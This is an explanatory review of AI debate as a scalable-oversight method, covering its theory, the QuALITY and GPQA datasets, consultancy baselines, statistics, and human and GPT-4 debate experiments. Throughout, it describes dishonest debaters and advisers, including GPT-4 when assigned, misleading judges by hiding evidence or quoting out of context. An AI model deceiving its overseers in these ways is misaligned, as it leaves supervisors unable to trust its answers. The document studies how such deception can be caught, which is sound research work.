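# Judge accuracy in AI debate on graduate-level science questions and long-document reading comprehension

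## What is an AI debate, and how is the judge's accuracy measured?

AI debate is a method for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two models, the debaters, argue for different answers to the same question. A judge who knows less than either debater reads the arguments and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models. Most experiments since then have had the narrower aim of measuring how often the judge picks the right answer.

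Researchers proposed debate to address a problem with how developers train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works while the people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people can't, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Researchers call supervision methods that might still work in such cases "scalable oversight". Sam Bowman, who works on these methods, gave an example in a late 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. If a model proposes molecules that might treat a new disease, the proposal is of little use unless someone can tell whether it is sound.

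### The debate game

In an AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), so each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge learns something that could reverse the decision, and the exchange stops when neither debater expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line through a very large tree of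 possible arguments, rather than covering every consideration for and against both places. Because two strong opponents chose that line, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

An analogy with computational complexity makes the idea more exact. Suppose the judge is an algorithm $H$ instead of a human, and its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question $q$. Working alone, $H$ can settle the questions in the class P. If a model supplies evidence $x$ and $H$ only has to check it, $H$ can settle the questions in NP, which have the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. If an opponent then answers with $y$, the first player wins only if $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, so the evidence has to survive every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With polynomially many turns and optimal play, debate can settle the questions in PSPACE, the class of questions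 that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. Subtraction gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract, then check whether that number is prime. A range of $2^n$ numbers takes about $n$ halvings. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, because they don't expect trainable models to play anywhere near that well.

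Debate then depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Between two debaters of equal ability, the one defending a false answer should have the harder job. If the assumption holds, the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and a model that trains by playing against itself should gradually become more honest. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical matter that could hold in one setting and fail in another.

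"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on images because the language models of 2018 could not argue usefully. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest player won on 88.9% of images when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest player's success depended heavily on the liar having to commit to one false digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest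 debater couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. The results are encouraging, but because the experiment compares debate with random pixels, it can't separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of having someone choose informative pixels.

Irving and colleagues also listed reasons why the scheme might fail with people. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion (belief bias), so a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes may be impossible to beat. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues also questioned whether the central assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

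In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Most experiments assign the sides instead, which guarantees that one debater defends something false. That is a sensible way to test whether the honest debater wins, but the transcripts contain more lying than the proposal calls for. The theory also concerns debaters that have finished training on the judge's verdicts, whereas most experiments prompt existing models to argue.

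### Two sets of questions

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers that the judge can't find unaided. In 2018, few models were better than people at any suitable task, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. In this setup, called information asymmetry, the debaters have a source of information that the judge cannot see. A dataset of questions about long stories suits it well.

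*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of the same name to test whether models could understand long documents. It has 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about 381 texts. Most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words and average 5,159 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, who read each text in full before writing questions about it. Other readers then checked the questions under two conditions.

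In the hurried condition, five people per question read the question and the options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had 5 seconds to answer. They got 48.2% right. In the untimed condition, three or five people read the whole text before answering, and Pang and colleagues dropped any question that most of these readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. The hard subset consists of the 3,360 questions, half of the dataset, that most of the hurried readers got wrong.

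To estimate how well careful readers can do, Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions to new readers, three per question, with no time limit. The majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The hard questions are therefore fairly easy for someone who has read the story but hard to answer by searching, and a debate experiment needs that gap. However, untimed readers said that a hard question needed a third or more of the text only 26.1% of the time. A well-chosen paragraph is often enough, so the task is easier for a judge who sees only excerpts than the length of the stories suggests.

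In the debate experiments, the debaters can read the story but the judge can't. The judge chooses between two of the four original options, the correct answer and one wrong answer (a distractor), so guessing scores 50%. Michael and colleagues used the distractor that QuALITY's readers had rated the most tempting, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Both groups kept only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which should raise the ceiling above 89%. Background knowledge is little help because the stories are fiction. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

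The judge still needs some evidence from the story, or the debaters could invent the plot. Debaters may therefore quote the story, and a quote is verified if software finds it there word for word. This check doesn't prevent a debater from quoting out of context. The excerpts are also small. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story per round.

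In his talk, Bowman, a co-author of the QuALITY dataset, described a built-in limit of the dataset. If a debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can read it and ignore the arguments. Experimenters also have to keep judges off the internet, where the stories are freely available. In these experiments the judge's only handicap is not having the document, whereas a judge facing a much more capable system would lack the knowledge and skill to follow the subject even with every document.

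David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023 with that second situation in mind. People with PhD-level training wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the team checked that another specialist in the same subfield could answer them. Specialists in other fields did poorly, even with a search engine and half an hour or more. Bowman adds in his slides for the talk that the questions tend to need tradecraft, the working knowledge of a field that people rarely write down.

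The dataset has 448 questions. According to AI-Radar's *GPQA*, a reference page, experts in the field score about 65% and non-experts with web access about 34%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the same scores for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, so secondary sources disagree about which set the scores describe. With experts at 65%, either specialists often make mistakes on these questions or some answers in the key are doubtful. Doubtful answers would affect judge accuracy, which measures only agreement with the key.

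On GPQA the debaters hold no hidden text, so they have an advantage over the judge only if they are better at science. This was an obstacle in 2023, when GPT-4 with web search scored 39%, but as of 2026 the best models score above 95% on the Diamond questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also introduces a version with information asymmetry, GPQA-extractive, in which the debaters receive an expert's written explanation of the correct answer and may quote from it, while the judge sees only what they quote. Comparing the two versions shows how much the hidden text affects the judge's accuracy when the subject matter is the same.

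### Protocols and baselines

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer the dataset marks as correct. This number means little on its own, so researchers compare the judge's accuracy under debate with its accuracy under several other arrangements.

| Protocol | What the judge has to go on | Who decides which answer the AI defends |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and the options | No AI takes part |
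| Judge with the text | The question, the options and the full source text | No AI takes part |
| Debate | Arguments from two debaters for opposite answers | The experimenters |
| Consultancy | Answers from one adviser whom the judge can question | The experimenters, who assign the right and the wrong answer equally often |
| Open debate | Arguments from two debaters for opposite answers | One debater chooses, and the opponent takes the other answer |
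| Open consultancy | Answers from one adviser whom the judge can question | The adviser |

For the two baselines without an AI, Khan and colleagues call the judge alone "naive" and the judge with the text "expert", while Kenton and colleagues use "QA without article" and "QA with article". The judge alone sets the floor, because a protocol that can't beat it hasn't helped the judge. The judge with the text sets a rough ceiling, but only where there is a text, so ordinary GPQA has no ceiling of this kind. Kenton and colleagues say that strong evidence for debate would be accuracy clearly above that of the judge alone, or even equal to that of the judge with the text.

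To keep the comparison between debate and consultancy fair, Khan and colleagues ran both for three rounds. The adviser could write up to 300 words per round and each debater up to 150, so the judge had at most 900 words to read in either format. The researchers also measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side won by being the better model.

Judge accuracy differs from a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge picks that debater's answer, whether or not it is correct. Win rate measures persuasiveness, and researchers can compute it without an answer key, so they can use it as a training signal even on questions that no person can answer. This is why they want to know whether more persuasive debaters also make judges more accurate.

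### The accuracy of consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, one person facing one expert who may be arguing for a falsehood. In their experiment chance decided which answer the adviser got. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the adviser defending the right answer and once with the adviser defending the wrong one. The accuracy of the protocol is the mean of the two:

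$$A_{\text{consultancy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{honest}} + A_{\text{dishonest}}\right)$$

A hypothetical judge who is right 95% of the time when the adviser is honest and 55% of the time when the adviser is dishonest scores (95 + 55) / 2 = 75%. This average doesn't show that the judge believes dishonest advisers 45% of the time. A judge who was right 75% of the time in both conditions would have the same average but would believe dishonest advisers only 25% of the time. A judge who believed every adviser would score 100% with honest advisers and 0% with dishonest ones, for an average of 50%.

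The equal split gives both answers the same starting odds, as in a debate, so the judge learns nothing from which answer the adviser favours. But it also makes consultancy a weak baseline, because in half of the consultancies nobody argues for the correct answer, and the judge has to work it out from an adviser who is trying to hide it. A real assistant would presumably be right more than half the time. If the adviser is right with probability $p$, the invented judge's accuracy becomes $95p + 55(1-p)$, which is 91% at $p = 0.9$. Suppose that the same judge is 80% accurate with debate. Debate then beats the 50/50 consultancy by five points, but it does worse than consultancy with any adviser who is right more than 62.5% of the time (assuming that the judge's two accuracies stay the same as $p$ changes, which they may not).

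Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline for this reason. The comparison is still relevant because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, the usual situation once a model is in use, is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Only the share of wrong answers is artificial. The 55% figure matters most to someone worried about a deceptive model, however rarely the model is wrong. For judging whether debate adds anything in ordinary use, a comparison with the judge alone is more informative than a win over consultancy.

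### How small a difference can these experiments detect?

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions for each of their nine tasks. If a judge's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error on 128 questions is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 128}$, or about 3.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so an observed accuracy of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 67.5% to 82.5%.

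If two protocols were each tested on their own 128 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their accuracies would be about 10.6 points, larger than the margin on either accuracy alone. An eight-point lead could then easily be luck. Testing both protocols on the same questions reduces this margin, because questions on which they agree don't affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 128, and debate is right on 14 of those and consultancy on 6. Debate then leads by 6.3 points with a margin of about 6.8, so the interval still includes zero. This uncertainty is one reason Kenton and colleagues report their main results for groups of tasks. Three tasks together have 384 questions, which shrinks the margin on a single accuracy to about 4.3 points, but pooling obscures any differences between tasks such as QuALITY and GPQA-extractive.

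Asking the judge the same question twice adds less information than asking a new one, because the two answers are correlated. Kenton and colleagues ask most questions twice with the options swapped, and they average each pair before computing a confidence interval. The number of distinct questions then limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. At 75% accuracy, a margin of error of two percentage points requires about 1,800 questions, roughly four times as many as GPQA contains.

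## Do arguments written by people help a judge answer questions about a long story?

In the earliest debate experiments on QuALITY, people wrote the arguments. Bowman explained in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that language models could barely handle texts of that length, so skilled people stood in for the more capable models that developers might later have to supervise. His group at New York University ran three such experiments. Reading the arguments didn't make judges more accurate in the two from 2022. In the 2023 experiment, judges' accuracy was about ten points higher with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser. That experiment also changed what judges could see and compared debate with a different baseline, so its result doesn't contradict the earlier two.

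### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. They hired 14 freelance writers from 112 applicants, based partly on a paid writing test. The writers read each story and argued for the answers they were assigned, with up to 500 characters and one to three excerpts from the text per argument. Each time a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published dataset contains 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions about 112 texts.

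One question asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The correct answer is that he didn't expect anyone in a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer concerns his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending it quoted a line from the story in which Pond would have preferred a more tangible reward. Both sides could cite real evidence, so the judge had to decide which evidence answered the question.

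The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with the whole story, far too little to read it, and could click an excerpt to jump to its place in the text. Parrish and colleagues compared three conditions, with three judges per question in each, and reported accuracy separately by whether a distractor had tempted QuALITY's hurried readers, its careful readers, or both.

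| What the judge could see | Distractor tempted both groups | Hurried readers only | Careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and excerpts | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Their baseline of story and excerpts was demanding because it already included part of a debate, the best evidence picked out by a writer on each side. The null result is therefore about what the written arguments add to that evidence. Judges who saw both excerpts and arguments still did somewhat better than judges who had only the story.

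Many judges may have barely read the arguments. The median judge took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 seconds without them. Two arguments of the maximum length total roughly 175 words, which would take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, some after the arguments had misled them. Judges who said they read the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy.

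The arguments influenced some choices, but not in a useful way. Judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more likely for every extra excerpt. Arguments for correct answers were no longer on average than arguments for incorrect ones, so a preference for length couldn't help a judge pick the correct answer.

Parrish and colleagues doubted that the time limit explained the result, because varying the limit between 60, 90 and 120 seconds had made almost no difference in a pilot. They suspected the problem was that neither writer replied to the other, so nobody showed the judge what was wrong with a misleading argument. The case for debate in the original proposal depends on such replies.

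### Adding counter-arguments

The group tested this explanation in a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Freelance writers saw the existing arguments for both answers and wrote a rebuttal to one of them, adding further excerpts if they wanted. Judges made one decision after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. In a control condition, judges had the same stories and excerpts but no arguments.

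This time, Parrish and colleagues chose the judges more selectively and gave them more time. They recruited 32 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the full story. That was enough time for most judgments, since in the pilot the selected judges had typically needed 73 seconds for the opening arguments, 56 for the rebuttals and 117 for the story.

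Judges could also abstain. Under the mild incentive, the payments made answering worthwhile once a judge was about 60% sure. Under the strong incentive, the threshold was 75%. The table below shows the results after the rebuttals, with abstentions left out of the last column.

| Condition | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when the judge answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild incentive, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
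| Mild incentive, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Strong incentive, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Strong incentive, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Arguments and rebuttals gave judges no advantage under either incentive. The three-point deficit under the mild incentive wasn't statistically significant, and with only 16 judges the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The rebuttals seem to have added little. Under the strong incentive, the share of correct answers rose between the two decisions by about four points for judges who saw rebuttals and about three points for judges who saw only the additional excerpts.

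Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Two members of the team rated every argument and rebuttal for four stories on a ten-point scale, and the average for each type was above 7. They also found that 90% of the rebuttals supporting a correct answer, and 85% of those supporting an incorrect one, responded directly to the argument they were meant to rebut. But the exchange ended with the rebuttals, so the person who wrote the opening argument never had to defend it, and a judge who was still confused couldn't ask either side anything.

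The raters also noticed two kinds of question. On some, one answer was plainly false, and the writer defending it had to take facts out of context or lie. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible even though one was better. Parrish and colleagues suspect that interpretive questions make this dataset especially hard for debate. On these questions there may be no lie to expose, so the honest side loses the advantage that debate relies on.

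### Debates that continue until the judge stops them

Michael and colleagues changed most of the design. They ran the experiment from February to August 2023 with 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Judges saw only the verified quotes from the story. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that a careful reader could answer from one or two sentences, because a single quote might settle them.

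The judge began each debate by reading the question and stating a probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. Next, the judge commented or asked questions and the debaters replied in turn, and this repeated until the judge chose to stop. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotes. For an adviser in a consultancy, both limits were twice as high.

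Because a judge who prolonged a debate would gradually see more of the story, the scoring rule charged for extra rounds:

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

Here $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who declared 50/50 at once would score −1. A judge who continued twice and finished 90% sure of the correct answer would score about −0.25, while the same confidence in the wrong answer would score about −3.4. Judges therefore did best to report their real confidence and stop when another round seemed unlikely to change it. Each debater's score was $\log_2$ of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. The scores affected only a leaderboard, since judges earned an hourly wage.

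In a debate about *The Cool War*, which Michael and colleagues picked as an illustration, the judge first leaned toward the wrong answer but later came to favor the right one. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued, correctly, that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the other that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements the judge gave the correct answer a 30% probability, because the quotes supporting it didn't seem to concern the sale. The judge then asked both debaters for particular passages and for context. The honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov planted an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and pointed out that this happened after the sale. The judge's probability rose to 60% and then to 99%, partly because the opponent hadn't contested the later evidence.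 On the same question, a judge who had only a human adviser reached the wrong answer.

### What Michael and colleagues found

Michael and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4 argued, so the experiment had four settings. A person judged in all four. The table gives the number of sessions, the judge's accuracy, the average number of rounds, the amount of newly quoted text per round (out of a possible 500 characters), and the judge's average score.

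| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Rounds | New quotes per round | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Judges were more accurate with two human debaters than with one human adviser (p = 0.04). The debates also took fewer rounds, and their transcripts were 68% as long. On average, judges saw about 3.5% of a story in debates and about 5.8% with a single adviser.

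Perfect accuracy wasn't possible on these questions. After each session, the debaters rated whether the answer marked as correct was in fact correct. They considered it fully disputable about 10% of the time and more likely wrong than right about 3% of the time. If a disputable question counts as half a correct answer, the ceiling is about 92.5%, and human debate fell 8.5 points below that. The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because participants could sometimes guess which answer the question writer had intended even when they disagreed with it.

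Judges in the consultancies went wrong mostly when the adviser was dishonest, accepting the wrong answer in 40% of those sessions. If honest and dishonest advisers were equally common, the average accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. The 40% error rate is lower than the 50% expected if an adviser refused to answer questions and the judge had to guess. Refusing would not have worked, because the judge could see which answer the adviser was defending and a refusal to discuss it would have been an obvious sign of dishonesty. Dishonest advisers had to keep talking and producing real quotes, which gave a persistent judge some chance of catching them.

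The pattern was reversed when GPT-4 was the adviser. Judges were right 87% of the time when it was dishonest and only 74% when it was honest. Judges found that they could often catch it lying by asking about the other answer or requesting a summary of the whole story. Michael and colleagues suggest that its training to be helpful and honest made it bad at lying. When it was honest, judges had no lie to catch, so their doubts about it could persist to the end.

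The AI debaters also used evidence badly. They quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated them 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. With so little rebuttal and evidence, the AI debates gave judges few of the benefits an opponent is supposed to bring. These results come from one model with one set of prompts in mid-2023, and AI debaters did better on such questions within a year.

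Michael and colleagues nevertheless see a trend in the comparison. With skilled people arguing instead of GPT-4, a weak debater, accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). If that pattern continued with more capable models, debate would become more valuable as oversight became harder. But neither AI setting differed significantly from either human setting. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, with a rough 95% margin of error of 16 points. People and GPT-4 also differed in their willingness to deceive, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of skill.

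### How well did judges know when they were right?

A judge's stated confidence matters because a supervisor could set aside any debate that left the judge unsure. Judges in human debates were the best calibrated of the four groups. The gap between their confidence and their actual accuracy averaged 11 percentage points, compared with 16 or 17 in the other three groups. When judges were less than 90% confident, they tended to be too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies.

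Judges who were nearly certain were overconfident in every setting. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Bowman said in his talk that the judge confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. This is the more worrying number for the use he has in mind, where people would act on confident verdicts and discard the rest, because they would act on those errors too.

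Overconfidence also explains why the scores in the table are so low. A judge who declared 50/50 at the outset would score −1, which is better than the average in human consultancy and both AI settings, and only 0.11 worse than the average in human debate. The deduction for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the −1.24 in human consultancy. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always stated 74% confidence would score about −0.83 before that deduction, well above what judges achieved. The judges picked the right answer about three times in four, but they lost the benefit by being too confident when they were wrong.

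### Could more careful judges have avoided the errors?

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater neglected important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. A quarter of the failed debates ended after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement.

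Michael and colleagues infer that better participants would improve debate but make consultancy worse. An honest debater can learn to find the right passage, and a rule could require judges to wait for at least one more round. But a more skilled dishonest consultant would hide evidence more effectively. The argument is plausible, but the percentages describe only about 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so the 46% amounts to 11 transcripts. More practice would also help the dishonest debater. The researchers acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, in which case the 84% partly reflects dishonest debaters' mistakes.

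Honest debaters caused some of the errors themselves. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught lying, but Michael and colleagues left this to the judges, because people sometimes misread a story without meaning to deceive. Judges usually turned against an exposed liar anyway. In about two of the failed debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. The method depends on truth being the best strategy, but at least once an honest debater lied deliberately in the hope of winning.

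Bowman was less optimistic. He called the 84% both reassuring and worrying, and he saw no easy way to close the gap. The students had come in for several hours a week over several months and had discussed at length how to debate and judge carefully, but judges still weren't reliable.

### How firm is the ten-point difference?

The experiment measured the ten-point gain imprecisely. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Michael and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences in skill between judges, and the gain was barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.0487).

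The sessions also weren't a clean random sample, because several debates often concerned the same story and some concerned the same question. Outcomes varied about as much within a story as across the whole experiment, which suggests that this repetition did little harm. Timing is a more serious concern, because Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy baseline only in June, four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed in the meantime. When regular feedback sessions started, participants were experienced at human debate but still learning how to question an adviser. Some of the difference may therefore reflect practice, and the model adjusts for each judge's skill but not for their experience with a format.

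One commenter criticised the study's statistics on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, after habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, linked to it there. The commenter called the study in effect a negative result that academic incentives had led the researchers to present as promising. The commenter pointed out that only one comparison among the four settings was significant, and only barely, and that the researchers might not have corrected for testing several comparisons. Though sceptical of debate, the commenter had expected a larger effect.

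Michael replied that he considered the result positive and would have said so if he thought otherwise. The group had already published two null results, which is evidence against a habit of presenting everything as a success. He confirmed that they hadn't corrected for multiple tests, because the comparison between human debate and human consultancy was the main one and they had expected it to show a difference. Each human debate took about two hours, which limited the sample size. He also argued that debate could help only modestly in this experiment, because the debaters' advantage was knowing a story that takes half an hour to read, and a determined judge can learn a lot from even a dishonest adviser.

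The reply addresses the charge of spin better than it addresses the statistical complaint. Four settings allow six pairwise comparisons, and a standard correction for six would require a p-value below about 0.008. This result isn't close to that. The researchers wouldn't need the correction if they had chosen a single comparison in advance. They may well have done so before running the consultancies, but they can't have fixed the details before running the debates, because the consultancy baseline didn't exist yet. Debate probably beat this form of consultancy, but the margin could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The evidence that debates finished in fewer rounds is much stronger (p < 0.0001).

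Another author added in the same discussion that they and Michael had judged 36 of the human debates between them without an error, and that more careful judging might raise accuracy to at least 90%. The other judges must then have scored about 80% on the remaining 118 debates. The perfect record shows that near-full accuracy was possible on at least some questions, but these two judges had helped design the experiment, which is preparation an ordinary supervisor wouldn't have.

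### What changed between the null results and the positive one?

Michael and colleagues attribute their different result to three features of their design: debates could always continue, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't look at the story. The experiments differed in other ways too.

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Open-ended debate (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes per decision | Only the quotes debaters revealed |
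| Exchange | One argument per side | Arguments, then rebuttals | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| People arguing | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters, with months of practice |
| Comparison | Excerpts without arguments | Excerpts without arguments | One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half of the time |

The most important difference between the studies is what they compared. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help judges more than well-chosen excerpts alone, and the 2023 study tested whether adding an opponent improves on a lone adviser, so both findings could be true. Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw the quotes without the arguments, so they can't show that the arguing helped. The opponent may have helped mainly by showing the judge the right passages. Consultancy judges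 received more quoted text but were less accurate, which suggests that the choice of passages mattered more than the quantity, and a dishonest adviser has an incentive to choose unhelpful ones. Michael and colleagues favour a different explanation, that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, but their data fit both explanations.

Judges in 2023 had more room to improve than judges in 2022 because the story was hidden from them. They began near 50%, while the 2022 judges could search the text and were right about two-thirds of the time or more without arguments. A single adviser who was dishonest half of the time raised the 2023 judges' accuracy to 74%, and adding an opponent raised it to 84%. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from having any informed person to question. The 84% alone doesn't show that debate worked better than in 2022,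 because the judges faced different tasks.

The evidence for the other changes is weaker. Rebuttals alone made no difference in 2022, and the average debate in 2023 lasted only 2.7 rounds, so having more turns can't explain much on its own. The possibility of another round may matter more, because a debater who might have to answer for a lie has less reason to tell one. The failed debates that ended after one round are consistent with this, although judges who stopped early may simply have been less careful. The only evidence for letting judges ask questions comes from a pilot, in which debates without a participating judge left basic confusions unresolved and often ended too soon. Nobody compared competitive debaters with freelance writers under the same rules, so it is unknown how much the debaters' skill contributed.

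In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael still counted the human result as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models can argue well, though he cautioned that it came from a single domain. The domain was also favourable in two ways. Judges began with no opinion about the answer, so the experiment didn't test whether a debater can overcome a false belief the judge already holds. And a few sentences of text could usually settle the dispute, which isn't true of questions that depend on an expert's trained intuition or on a pattern across thousands of examples.

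## Do AI debaters help a judge answer questions about a long story?

In Michael and colleagues' mid-2023 experiment, judges did no better when GPT-4 argued against an opponent than when it argued alone. Khan and colleagues ran a larger experiment on the same kind of question from November 2023 to January 2024, with much more carefully prepared debaters. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, in which a single AI argues unopposed. Model judges were less accurate, at 76% in debates and 54% in consultancies, but debate helped them more.

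### Choosing the questions

Khan and colleagues used only QuALITY's science fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their judges were unlikely to have read. They kept only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and found unambiguous, and for which the question writer's own answer matched the answer key. This left 691 questions for the experiments with model judges. Each human judge could see only one question per story, because they would remember what they had read. This limited the human experiments to 200 questions, 47 of which formed the final test.

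Using the most tempting distractor as the wrong answer made the judge's task harder, but it also kept the debate going. Models trained with RLHF often concede when they have to defend something plainly false, which reveals the correct answer. The most tempting distractor usually has passages in the story that seem to support it, so the debater defending it can use them as evidence.

### How a debate ran

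Both debaters received the full story and the same instructions, apart from the answer each had to defend. They wrote simultaneously in each of the three rounds, so neither could reply to a statement until the next round. They were instructed to open the first round with some context for a judge who hadn't read the story, criticise the opponent's case in the second and answer criticism in the third. Before each statement, a debater could plan in a scratchpad hidden from everyone else. Statements had to be between 70 and 150 words, partly because model judges tend to favour longer arguments whatever their quality.

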